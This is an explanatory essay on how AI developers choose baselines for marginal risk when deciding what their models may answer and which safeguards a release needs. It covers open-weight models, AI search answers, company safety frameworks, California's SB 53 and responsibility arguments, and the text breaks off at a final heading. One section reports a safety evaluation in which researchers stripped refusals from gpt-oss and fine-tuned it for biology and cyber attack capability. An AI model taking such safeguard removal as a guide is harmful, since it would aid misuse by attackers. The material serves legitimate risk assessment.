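# Open-weight models, AI search answers and what counts as freely available information

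## What "freely available" means and why the comparison matters

AI companies have to decide how much their systems should help with tasks that could hurt people. They often consider whether the person asking could get the same help elsewhere. A chatbot that repeats a paragraph from a school chemistry book has probably made nobody more dangerous. This reasoning is sensible, but it depends on what "elsewhere" includes. That has become hard to settle because much of what people can now find elsewhere is AI output.

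Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text of their own. Training gives each model a long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that determine how it responds. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model only through its service, so the developer can refuse requests, filter answers or watch for suspicious patterns of use. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own equipment and alter them, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

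Safeguards keep a model from giving harmful help. They include training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its users. The developer of a hosted model can keep all of these in place and tighten them later, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model decides which to keep. A developer may therefore refuse a request knowing that the same person could take it to a model that nobody supervises.

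Many search engines now show an AI search answer, a reply written by a language model, above their links or instead of them. Someone who has never opened a chatbot can therefore get AI text by typing a question into a search engine.

Describing what a model adds requires a baseline, meaning the tools and sources a person is assumed to have already. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the baseline alone. Marginal risk is the extra risk a model brings over a stated baseline. It depends on uplift, but also on how many people attempt the task and how much damage a success would do. Total risk is the risk from all available systems together, whoever released them.

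Developers mostly work with marginal risk, and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody can put a firm number on a model's absolute risk, but a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute figures are uncertain. Other industries make similar comparisons. European transport regulators, for example, apply the principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. For AI, the paper lists several possible baselines: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model. These can give very different results, so a low marginal risk means little unless the developer says which baseline it used.

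### Two decisions that use a baseline

Developers make this comparison at two points, and it is easy to run them together.

One decision is whether to answer a particular request. The model has to respond within seconds, with little information about the person, according to rules that its developer has written and trained into it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes an easy case in which a user asks whether the Ebola virus is on the US government's list of regulated pathogens. The model should simply answer that it is, because the list is public and the answer gives no one a new ability.

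Availability does not always justify an answer, even at this level. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the home addresses and social security numbers of everyone who works at a company. OpenAI says the model should decline, even if the details have leaked online. Part of the harm comes from compiling the details, because a complete list may not exist online even if each item does.

The other decision is whether a whole model needs strong safeguards before release. Company staff make it, usually after a period of testing, under a different kind of document called a safety framework, which sets the protections required at each level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the *Model Spec*, which covers how models should behave across a wide range of situations, from the separate Preparedness Framework, which covers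 the risks from advanced capabilities and the safeguards those risks require.

A developer can be right to answer each request and still be wrong to conclude that the model needs no strong safeguards. A model might give a thousand answers, each of which a patient person could have found in a library, and still greatly help someone who would never have found, understood and combined them all. A request-by-request test would pass every answer, while a test of the whole model might show substantial uplift. Mistakes in the two decisions also differ in how many people they affect and how easily they can be corrected. A needless refusal wastes one user's time, and the developer can correct the rule later. Wrongly concluding that a model needs no strong safeguards affects everyone who uses it, and the company cannot recall the model once it has released the weights.

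Safety frameworks use different baselines. In the excerpts that Williams and colleagues collected, Amazon asks whether a model gives material uplift beyond public research or existing tools, "such as internet search". Microsoft compares its models with the tools and information now available, explicitly including "currently available open-weights models". Meta applies a stricter causal test, under which a model reaches the company's critical threshold only if a given catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. This condition becomes harder for any single model to meet as the alternatives become more capable.

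### One model, two results

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Suppose a novice attempting some harmful task has a 2% chance of completing it with the tools of 2021 and a 9% chance with today's open-weight models. A company has built a new hosted model, and tests without its safeguards put the novice's chance at 10%.

A novice succeeds 10% of the time with the new model, 9% with today's open-weight models and 2% with the tools of 2021. The new model therefore adds 8 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 1 over today's open-weight models. The 7-point difference comes from models that other people released. If the company has promised strong safeguards for any model that adds 5 points or more, it must build them under the 2021 baseline but not under the current one, even though the model is the same in both cases.

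Both subtractions are correct, but they measure different things. Of 1,000 such novices, about 20 would succeed with the 2021 tools, 90 with open-weight models and 100 with the new hosted model. If the company's safeguards worked perfectly and every novice it refused turned to an open-weight model, those safeguards would prevent 10 successes. The 1-point figure therefore measures what this company can still achieve today by acting alone. The 8-point figure measures how much novices' abilities have increased since before such models existed, regardless of who caused the change.

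The 1-point figure also rests on the assumption that the refused novices turn to the open-weight model. Williams and colleagues doubt that this always holds. People with bad intentions may not know that a more helpful model exists, and switching from a hosted model to one they must run themselves can take computing power and some technical skill. If half of the 1,000 would switch and the rest would fall back on the tools of 2021, the average chance without the new model is 5.5%, and the new model adds 4.5 points. "Available" can therefore mean that a thing exists, or that these people would find it and manage to use it. The second meaning is closer to what matters for risk, but it is much harder to measure.

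*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, names the two ends of this choice. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The more general term "current baseline" covers everything people can obtain today, including AI search answers. The review found that developers are inconsistent in specifying which kind they use. In the example, a company could therefore report either the 1 or the 8 as marginal risk, and a reader might be unable to tell which baseline it had used.

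### Where the developers' own rules leave the question

For single requests, a definition is best sought in the document each company writes to govern its models' behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls *Claude's Constitution* "the final authority on our vision for Claude". In the January 2026 edition, the factors Claude should weigh before helping with something potentially harmful include how much its help adds beyond what is freely available. By itself, the phrase fits a library book, a page of search results and an answer from a downloaded model equally well, so it does not settle whether AI output counts.

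OpenAI's rules have changed on this point. The company published a first draft of its *Model Spec* in May 2024, and *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists a rule against providing "information hazards", meaning information that could help someone do serious harm. A news article from the time, *Openai model spec behavior rules guidelines artificial intelligence*, reproduces the wording, which included an explicit test of availability. The model was not to give instructions for creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, but by default it should provide information that had other reasonable uses or was "generally easy to find online".

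By October 2025, OpenAI had removed that test from the rule. The company now told its models to withhold detailed, actionable steps for dangerous activities whatever the context, except in some cases where the user supplies the material and asks the model to transform it. The rule has no exemption for information people can find elsewhere, and it does not mention AI sources. But applying it still requires a comparison. Where information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should stay factual and leave out detail that could "amplify the risk of harm", and judging whether something amplifies a risk requires considering how large the risk was before.

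OpenAI has since replaced that edition with one built around five values, including harm minimization. It announced the new version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new text "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. This makes it likely, but not certain, that the approach to hazardous information carried over.

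### How the comparison became uncertain

When developers first wrote such rules, "easy to find online" needed little explanation. The alternatives to a language model were textbooks, journal articles and search engines that returned links to pages written almost entirely by people. A company could ask whether a novice could learn more from its model than from an hour of searching, and everyone understood roughly what that hour involved.

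As capable open-weight models became available for anyone to download, companies began to refer to other developers' models in their policies. Williams and colleagues trace this recent change. Anthropic's original 2023 policy mentioned other developers' conduct only as grounds for loosening its own restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the company widened that provision in October 2024. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind made no comparison with other developers, but both companies added one in early 2025. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework, and at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

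Search engines have changed as well, so limiting the comparison to search may no longer keep AI out of it. Amazon's phrase "internet search" described a list of links in 2021. Today it can also describe a service that generates an answer from web pages, some of which a model may have written. A company that tests its model against "search" without specifying the kind may be testing it against another company's AI.

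Developers and their critics have three broad answers to what the baseline should contain. Some would count everything people can obtain today, including open-weight models and AI search answers, because a refusal prevents little when people can easily get the same help elsewhere. Others would count only sources that predate modern AI or exclude it, so that one company's release cannot make the next company's model look harmless. A third group would set in advance the level of danger at which a model needs strong safeguards, and let a developer depart from it only under stated conditions, such as proof that a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker protections.

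## The case for counting everything people can get today, including AI

People who favour a current baseline argue that refusing to help with a harmful task lowers the chance of harm only to the extent that the hosted model would have given more help than the person can still find elsewhere. If that person can get equally good help from an open-weight model within the hour, the refusal changes only where they get it. A company that leaves the open-weight model out of its baseline will overestimate how much more help its own model would have given, and will credit its refusals with preventing harm that they did not prevent.

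Let p be the chance that a malicious person succeeds with the hosted model's help, and q the chance that the same person succeeds with the best alternative they would really use. If m such people ask, and each success does harm H, refusing them all prevents m(p − q)H of expected harm. If n legitimate users make the same request and each loses something worth c when refused, their total loss is nc. Refusing is worthwhile when m(p − q)H is greater than nc. As open-weight models improve, q rises towards p and refusals prevent less harm, while legitimate users keep losing out. In the previous section's invented example, a company that based q on the tools of 2021 instead of today's open-weight models would overstate the harm its refusals prevent by a factor of eight.

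Companies can still have good reason to refuse requests. When H is very large, as with a weapon that could kill thousands, even a one-point difference can outweigh the inconvenience to a great many users.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the safety measures on hosted models can complicate or prevent legitimate research. In one example, researchers simulating human behaviour, including toxic speech, used a model without safety filters because most hosted models would have suppressed the output. Computer security has the same problem on a larger scale, since a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Meta's current policy for its most capable models, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, commits the company to reducing this kind of over-blocking and to offering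 such capabilities to trusted customers where appropriate.

It is less clear how large c is. If a malicious person can easily switch to an open-weight model, a legitimate user often can too, and then c is small for the same reason that p − q is small. The argument is strongest where malicious people can switch but legitimate users cannot, for instance because their employers allow only approved services.

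### The framework behind the argument

Kapoor and colleagues wrote during a dispute about whether governments should restrict open-weight models. A US executive order had just required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of such models, and researchers had published a series of warnings about misuse. Many of these warnings showed that a model could help with something harmful but did not establish what people could already do without the model. For example, one study found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The same information was on the internet, so this finding alone could not show that the models had made anyone more dangerous.

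They proposed an assessment in six steps, which they based on the way computer-security specialists analyse threats:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to that risk, given those defences.
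5. Ask how easily defenders can adapt, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies against these steps, one for each commonly discussed kind of misuse. Six were incomplete, and four had no evidence for step 4, which assesses whether anything had got worse. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish an increase in risk by itself.

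Following the steps leads to different conclusions for different kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use similar tools to find and patch the flaws, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models this way. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software and face-swapping tools had existed for years, but people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and pass the adapted model on to others with no technical skill, who could often run it on a laptop or phone.

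Such judgements go out of date, so a company that relies on a comparison has to keep repeating it. The one about software flaws was made in February 2024 on the explicit assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Meta now lists the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software among the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent.

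A company that counts existing open-weight models in its baseline also goes further than this paper did. In steps 2 and 3, Kapoor and colleagues set open models aside and ask how much risk exists without them. They allow other comparisons, including with hosted models, but their basic question is how much risk open models add as a class. The company instead measures how much risk one more model adds to those already released, which can be close to nothing even when the class as a whole has added a great deal.

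### How developers write the comparison into their policies

Industry bodies and companies have adopted the idea to different degrees. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says safety frameworks are especially valuable when a model raises marginal risk and is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". On that view, a model that only duplicates what people already have is a poor candidate for the heaviest precautions.

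Microsoft adopted the argument early. In comments to the US government on open-weight models, Microsoft (2024) asked officials to promote assessments of the marginal risk of releasing weights "compared to existing systems". The company has since written the comparison into its own policy, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) keeps the previous edition's reference to open-weight models. Staff first test whether a model has a dangerous capability, trying to bring out its full ability. They then consider outside factors, including how much the model adds to the tools and information people already have, and rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. Only high and critical ratings require further review and extra safeguards before release. A strong open-weight model could therefore, in principle, lower the rating of one of Microsoft's models from high to medium and remove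 those requirements.

Microsoft does not explain how much weight it gives the comparison. In the 2025 wording that Williams and colleagues reproduce, the test results and outside factors "then inform" the rating. In the 2026 edition, they "may also inform" it, which leaves staff freer to disregard them.

In its uplift studies, Amazon compares people who have the model being tested with people who have other existing resources. It does not specify whether those resources include another developer's model, a question that matters more now that Amazon supplies such models itself. When it announced its open-weight model Ergo in December, Amazon (2026) reported a score of 65.4 on a private set of tasks from its own businesses. Two hosted models of the previous generation, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, scored 55.3 and 40.8, while their successors, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, scored 80.8 and 85.3. The gap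 between Ergo and GPT-6 Astra was much wider on a benchmark of scientific work, where they scored 21.3 and 67.9. These results show that an open-weight model can be a fair substitute for one kind of work and a poor one for another, although the tests do not measure dangerous abilities. A company using a current baseline therefore has to make the comparison separately for each kind of harm.

Meta's first framework had the strictest version, a test of what a model would "uniquely enable". *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which announced that framework, added that Meta would take the technology's benefits into account. The company has since adopted a lower bar. A model now counts as high risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, even if other models would also have made that scenario possible. "Uniquely enable" now appears in only one of the two routes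 to the critical level, the one for a model whose risk Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment.

To decide which catastrophes its policy covers, Meta asks whether people could already cause them, at the same scale and cost, using existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". It also evaluates a "reference class" of comparable models, including other developers', to anticipate risks and give context in its published reports. But nothing in the policy lets Meta relax because a rival's model is equally dangerous. Of the three companies, only Microsoft now expressly counts other developers' open-weight models when it rates a model's danger.

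### Scaling precautions to the frontier

A developer can also use the comparison to decide how much checking a model needs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced it jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. The framework starts from the same premise as the 2024 paper, that an open model adds very little risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities.

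Tse and colleagues then base the precautions on how a model compares with the best hosted models. A release that would exceed them needs the most intensive evaluation beforehand, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards. The developer of a model that only matches them should follow standardised evaluation methods and shared safety guidance. For a model well below that level, a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and its users are enough.

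Hosted models are a questionable yardstick because a malicious user cannot freely use a capability that exists only behind refusals, filters and monitoring. An open-weight model that equals the best hosted one may therefore give that user something new. Tse and colleagues allow for this elsewhere in the framework. They want developers to test altered copies of a model to find the worst anyone could do with the weights, and they treat an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. A favourable comparison reduces the work required before release but does not by itself permit release, and they would suspend any release that crosses one of their "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes.

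Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 is an example of this kind of caution. The company cited the danger of misuse and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model as a hosted service. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss before releasing it

The most detailed public example of a release decision that used a current baseline is OpenAI's August 2025 decision on releasing the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of language models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to establish how much the more capable model could add to the help already available for biological and cyber attacks.

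Testing the model only as released would have missed much of the danger, because people who download weights can alter them. The researchers therefore made versions that no longer refused requests, and trained them further to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

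Because OpenAI could do little about misuse after release, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than in the company's earlier releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. They seem to have reasoned that release is the last moment the company has any control, so it should ask what the release itself changes. One might instead have expected an irreversible step to make a company look harder at the total danger.

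The three open-weight models in the comparison, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all came from Chinese developers. The comparison also included a commercial research service, apparently built on a DeepSeek model, to estimate what an open-weight model could do with web access. The hosted model was OpenAI's own o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what a determined person might extract from the public one. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" level, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

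On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was generally stronger than the open-weight models, but mostly by a small margin. It roughly equalled Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge, did slightly better than DeepSeek's model at finding errors in written procedures, and was within the margin of error of all three open-weight models on long written answers. It was clearly ahead of them only on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. It remained below human experts at debugging procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with web access.

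In cybersecurity, where o3 was the only comparison, the extra training achieved very little. No version of gpt-oss outscored o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights might add slightly to the biological capability people could already get, without significantly advancing it. OpenAI published the weights, and the researchers write that their findings contributed to the decision.

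The comparison was stricter than necessary in one respect, because OpenAI altered only its own model. The rival models might have scored higher with the same treatment, which would have made the added risk look even smaller. But the researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they acknowledge that someone else might get more capability out of gpt-oss than they did. Some of their error margins were several points wide, as large as the differences they were trying to measure.

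The decision also did not seriously test the current baseline. The altered model performed at about the level of o3 or below it, suggesting it was acceptable in absolute terms, and it added little beyond other open-weight models. Either finding alone would have favoured release. A harder case would be a model that crosses the High level after a rival's open-weight model has already done so, because then only the comparison would favour release. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, since a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if each one adds little.

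### Whether the least careful developer sets the standard

The main objection applies to that harder case. Williams and colleagues argue that if companies measure risk against their competitors' models, the least responsible company sets the baseline for the industry. Once one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, every other company can calculate that its own safeguards achieve less than before. They write that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

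Companies that make the comparison reply that the other developer's release caused the added risk. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that such a release could raise the baseline risk of severe harm and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". In its policy of the same year, Anthropic described the increase "attributable to us" as small. If a company ignores the careless release, the added risk remains, and the company keeps turning away legitimate users for little gain in safety. It could instead press for action against the source of the problem. Anthropic committed to doing this by making the case for regulation to the US government.

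This reply answers the airline comparison fairly well for deliberate misuse. Passengers on a careful airline are no less safe because another airline's planes crash, whereas a malicious person can pick whichever model helps most. Williams and colleagues themselves mention a closer parallel from biological research. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more fairly low, although those laboratories are strictly regulated and AI developers are not. The airline comparison does hold for accidents. A model that gives bad medical advice harms its own users even if many other models do the same, so a company cannot excuse that harm by pointing to what is available elsewhere.

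Even with misuse, showing that one's contribution is small does not settle who is responsible. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could correctly argue that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

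A defender of the current baseline can answer that liability settles who pays after harm occurs, while a baseline helps a company decide which precautions would prevent it. That is a good answer for a company that can treat everyone else's conduct as fixed, but it is less convincing for a large developer whose own releases change what others can count as available. For example, OpenAI and Amazon have published open-weight models, and under its clause Microsoft now judges its own models against tools that include them.

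## The case for measuring against sources that predate or exclude AI

Companies and lawmakers have built pre-AI baselines in two ways. Some choose a past year and count only what people could obtain then. Others exclude AI as a source and count everything else, however recent. The two methods usually give the same result, but a new textbook counts only under the second, and they sometimes differ on web pages written by AI.

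### Choosing a year

OpenAI measures biological and chemical weapons risk against the tools available in 2021, the last full year before it released ChatGPT. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level, and needs strong safeguards before release, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. Help is "counterfactual" if novices could not have got it with unlimited access to 2021 tools.

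OpenAI kept this definition in its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as Microsoft's policy. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework sorts models into three tiers of biological and chemical danger, and only the second tier refers to the tools of 2021. The first tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines" and doesn't specify a year.

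The same model could therefore fit both descriptions. If the AI answers in search engines became nearly as helpful as a new model, that model would offer little beyond those search engines but a great deal beyond the tools of 2021. OpenAI would presumably choose the higher tier, since it reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out.

The year also varies with the risk. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI compares a model's effect with what OpenAI researchers could do in 2024. For cyberattacks, it names no year and asks whether a model removes "existing bottlenecks", which change as the available tools improve.

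Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) used 2023 as its baseline. The company would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to its model and with "2023-level online resources", assuming they had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic wanted to understand how much risk the current generations of models were creating, but conceded in a footnote that the comparison is "hard to make in practice".

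The online resources of 2023 already included ChatGPT and GPT-4, so this baseline may not have been free of AI. Anthropic has since made the baseline explicit for one of its thresholds. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only "the best AI models as of 2023". That edition took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December.

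OpenAI tracks a danger only if people could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools "but without access to frontier AI". It gives the tools of 2021 as its example, so the test combines an exclusion with a date. Even those tools were not entirely free of AI, because developers could already pay to use GPT-3, a much weaker language model.

### Excluding AI as a kind of source

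The idea of excluding other developers' models goes back at least to September 2023, when Anthropic published the first edition of its policy. Anthropic (2023) defined its safety levels by risk relative to a baseline "excluding other advanced AI systems" and gave search engines and textbooks as examples of what people already had.

This baseline could change. Anthropic wrote that it might later reduce a model's protections if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became more widely available. But it would not count information that had become more available through other companies' language models. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and added that the fact that other models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

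Two years later, California put a similar exclusion into law with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which applies to developers who train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. One way a model could contribute is by giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon.

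Legislators then excluded from the definition any risk that comes from information people can find publicly in a "substantially similar form" and "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The term has no minimum size, so it covers small open-weight models as well as the very large models that the law regulates.

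Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group, whose recommendations SB 53 followed. The exemption for public information was one of several changes that narrowed the new bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators. The words about foundation models limit the exemption, because without them a company could have cited a rival's chatbot as the public source. Those words are easy to leave out, as the committee did when it summarised the change and referred only to "a publicly available source", although it gave the full wording later in the same document.

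### What the California exemption changes

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what companies must assess and disclose, not what a model must refuse. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce such risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection emphasised that the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures.

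If a hazardous passage appears in a textbook, a company may exclude the risk of its model repeating the passage from its SB 53 assessment, and can still train the model to refuse. If the passage can be found only by asking an open-weight model, the company cannot use the exemption, but SB 53 does not forbid its model from answering. Even without the exemption, repeating the passage counts as a catastrophic risk only if the company's model would "materially contribute" to an incident of the required size. The company could argue that its model's contribution is immaterial because the open-weight model already provides the passage, which would bring other companies' models back into the comparison. The definition does not clearly rule out that argument.

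Twenty facts scattered across twenty journal articles may not be in "substantially similar form" to a plan that puts them in order and explains how to use them. On that reading, a model that assembles such a plan falls outside the exemption even though every fact in the plan is public.

In the 2026 edition of its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary meaning rather than the statutory one, and leaves compliance with SB 53 to other documents.

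### One passage in four places

To show how these rules differ, the table takes a hazardous passage and shows whether it would count as already available under each rule if it appeared in only one of four places: a 2015 textbook, a 2026 AI search answer, the output of an open-weight model released in 2026, or an unlabelled AI-written web page from 2026.

| Where the passage appears | Tools of 2021 (OpenAI) | Best AI models of 2023 (Anthropic's 2026 policy) | No other advanced AI (Anthropic's 2023 policy) | SB 53 |
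|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 textbook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI search answer | No | Only if a 2023 model could have supplied it | No | No |
| Open-weight model's output | No | Only if a 2023 model could have supplied it | No | No |
| Unlabelled web page written by AI | No | Only if a 2023 model could have supplied it | No | Unclear |

The textbook counts everywhere, provided that people can get it. The AI search answer is less simple than it looks in the table, because such answers usually draw on web pages. If a person wrote one of those pages and it contains the passage in a similar form, the page counts under SB 53 even though the answer does not. In that case the search engine has only made an already available passage easier to find.

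Web pages are hard to classify under SB 53, which does not define "source". On a literal reading, a website is a source other than a foundation model, so anyone could turn a model's output into public information by posting it online. Given the exclusion's apparent purpose, it should also cover text that a model wrote and someone posted on a website. Anthropic's 2023 wording avoids this ambiguity by excluding the "effects" of other companies' language models, and a page that one of those models wrote is plainly an effect. Applying either the purpose-based reading or Anthropic's wording would require finding out who or what wrote the page, which is often impossible.

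A dated baseline avoids the problem because it excludes any page that first appeared after its date, whoever wrote it. But it also excludes new work by humans, which is a strange result. OpenAI's 2021 comparison would leave out a textbook that a human expert publishes in 2026 without any help from AI, although SB 53 and Anthropic's 2023 policy would count it.

### How small increases can hide a large one

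Alaga and Chen make the main argument for a pre-AI baseline in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. If companies compare each new model with the most dangerous models already available, every release in a series can appear safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

Extending the invented example from the first section shows this. A novice has a 2% chance of success with the tools of 2021, and each company has promised strong safeguards for any model that adds at least 5 percentage points. Suppose five companies publish the weights of a model, one after another, and each model raises the chance by 4 points. The novice's chance climbs to 6%, 10%, 14%, 18% and then 22%. Under a current baseline, no company reaches its limit, although 220 of every 1,000 novices can now succeed where 20 could before. Under the 2021 baseline, the second model counts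 as adding 8 points, so the second company has to stop and reconsider.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that the growth could be faster still, because using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". This would happen if developers judged each increase relative to the previous model's risk. Twenty releases, each 10% more dangerous than the last, would multiply the original risk by almost seven.

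Raman and colleagues' objection to comparing new models with existing ones is strongest for open-weight models. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a model that should not have been released stays in the baseline permanently and makes the next release look safer than it is. They call it "bad risk management policy" to make an open-weight release depend on a comparison with the previous one. They add that models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread, so a company allowed to choose any existing model for comparison will always find a dangerous one.

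Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a new language model with other available models, instead of with the web, can be valuable for judging what a particular release adds. They object to using it as the only comparison. Alaga and Chen do not reject comparisons between models either. They ask developers to state which baseline they are using, to be more open about the factors behind the risk, and to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A company could follow all of this advice while reporting both comparisons.

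The argument therefore shows that somebody has to track the increase since before modern AI, which a pre-AI baseline makes possible. But the argument does not show how large an increase is tolerable. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares company policies with government guidance, pointed out this gap in Anthropic's early plans. For one of its higher safety levels, Anthropic had tentatively set the limit where the risk of misuse from AI roughly equalled the risk of misuse without it, so a developer could stay within the limit and still help to double the total risk.

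### Responsibility when someone else would have caused the harm

Some people defend a pre-AI baseline on moral grounds. They argue that a company is responsible for harm its model helps cause, even if another company's model would have given the same help.

The opposing view relies on the legal "but-for" test, under which an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without that act. The test fails in Williams and colleagues' asbestos example, where a worker is exposed at five companies' mines and exposure at any two can cause cancer. The worker would have escaped the disease only if at least four of the companies had taken precautions. No company could have prevented it alone, so under the test none of them caused it, even though nobody else exposed the worker to asbestos.

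Williams and colleagues note that some legal systems abandon the test when several parties contribute to a harm. The NESS test, an alternative from the philosophy of law, asks whether an act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to cause the harm. Any two exposures form such a set, and removing either one would make it insufficient. All five companies therefore count as causes.

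Some misuse of AI has the same structure. Williams and colleagues mention sexual images made without the subject's consent, where several models may contribute to the harm done to one victim. More often, though, an attacker would use one company's model when another's was available as a substitute. The first company is then a cause of the attack in the ordinary sense, and the second has contributed nothing to it. Few people would excuse a shopkeeper who knowingly sold a weapon to a dangerous customer just because the shop next door would have sold one too.

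Williams and colleagues add that if a company recognises a risk, builds safeguards against it and later weakens them because a competitor has weakened its own, it will struggle to claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. They treat liability as a real possibility in principle and leave the full legal analysis to others.

A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* makes the moral argument more bluntly. It describes a hypothetical virus laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and rejects the idea that other people's dangerous work excuses one's own. The conclusion is reasonable, but the example leaves out the difficult case. If a second laboratory is equally careless, the monthly chance of a pandemic rises from 1% to almost 2%. Each laboratory still adds nearly its full share, so both are at fault even by marginal reasoning. The dispute about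 AI baselines is over deliberate misuse, where one model can replace another and a company's added contribution may be close to zero.

Taken strictly, the responsibility argument also removes the reason to have any baseline. If the existence of a substitute never excused anyone, a textbook would not excuse a chatbot's answer either. Supporters of a pre-AI baseline therefore need to explain why they count the textbook but exclude the open-weight model.

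A better reason to exclude AI from the baseline is that it prevents developers from using one another's models to justify their own releases. AI companies' decisions don't change what existing textbooks contain, but other companies' models come from developers who are making the same decision at about the same time. If two companies are about to release equally dangerous models, each can cite the other's model to show that its own adds nothing, and together they can excuse a risk that neither would have accepted alone. This reason is strongest while the companies can still influence one another, and weaker once a developer that ignores the others has published its weights.

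### Whether a frozen baseline goes out of date

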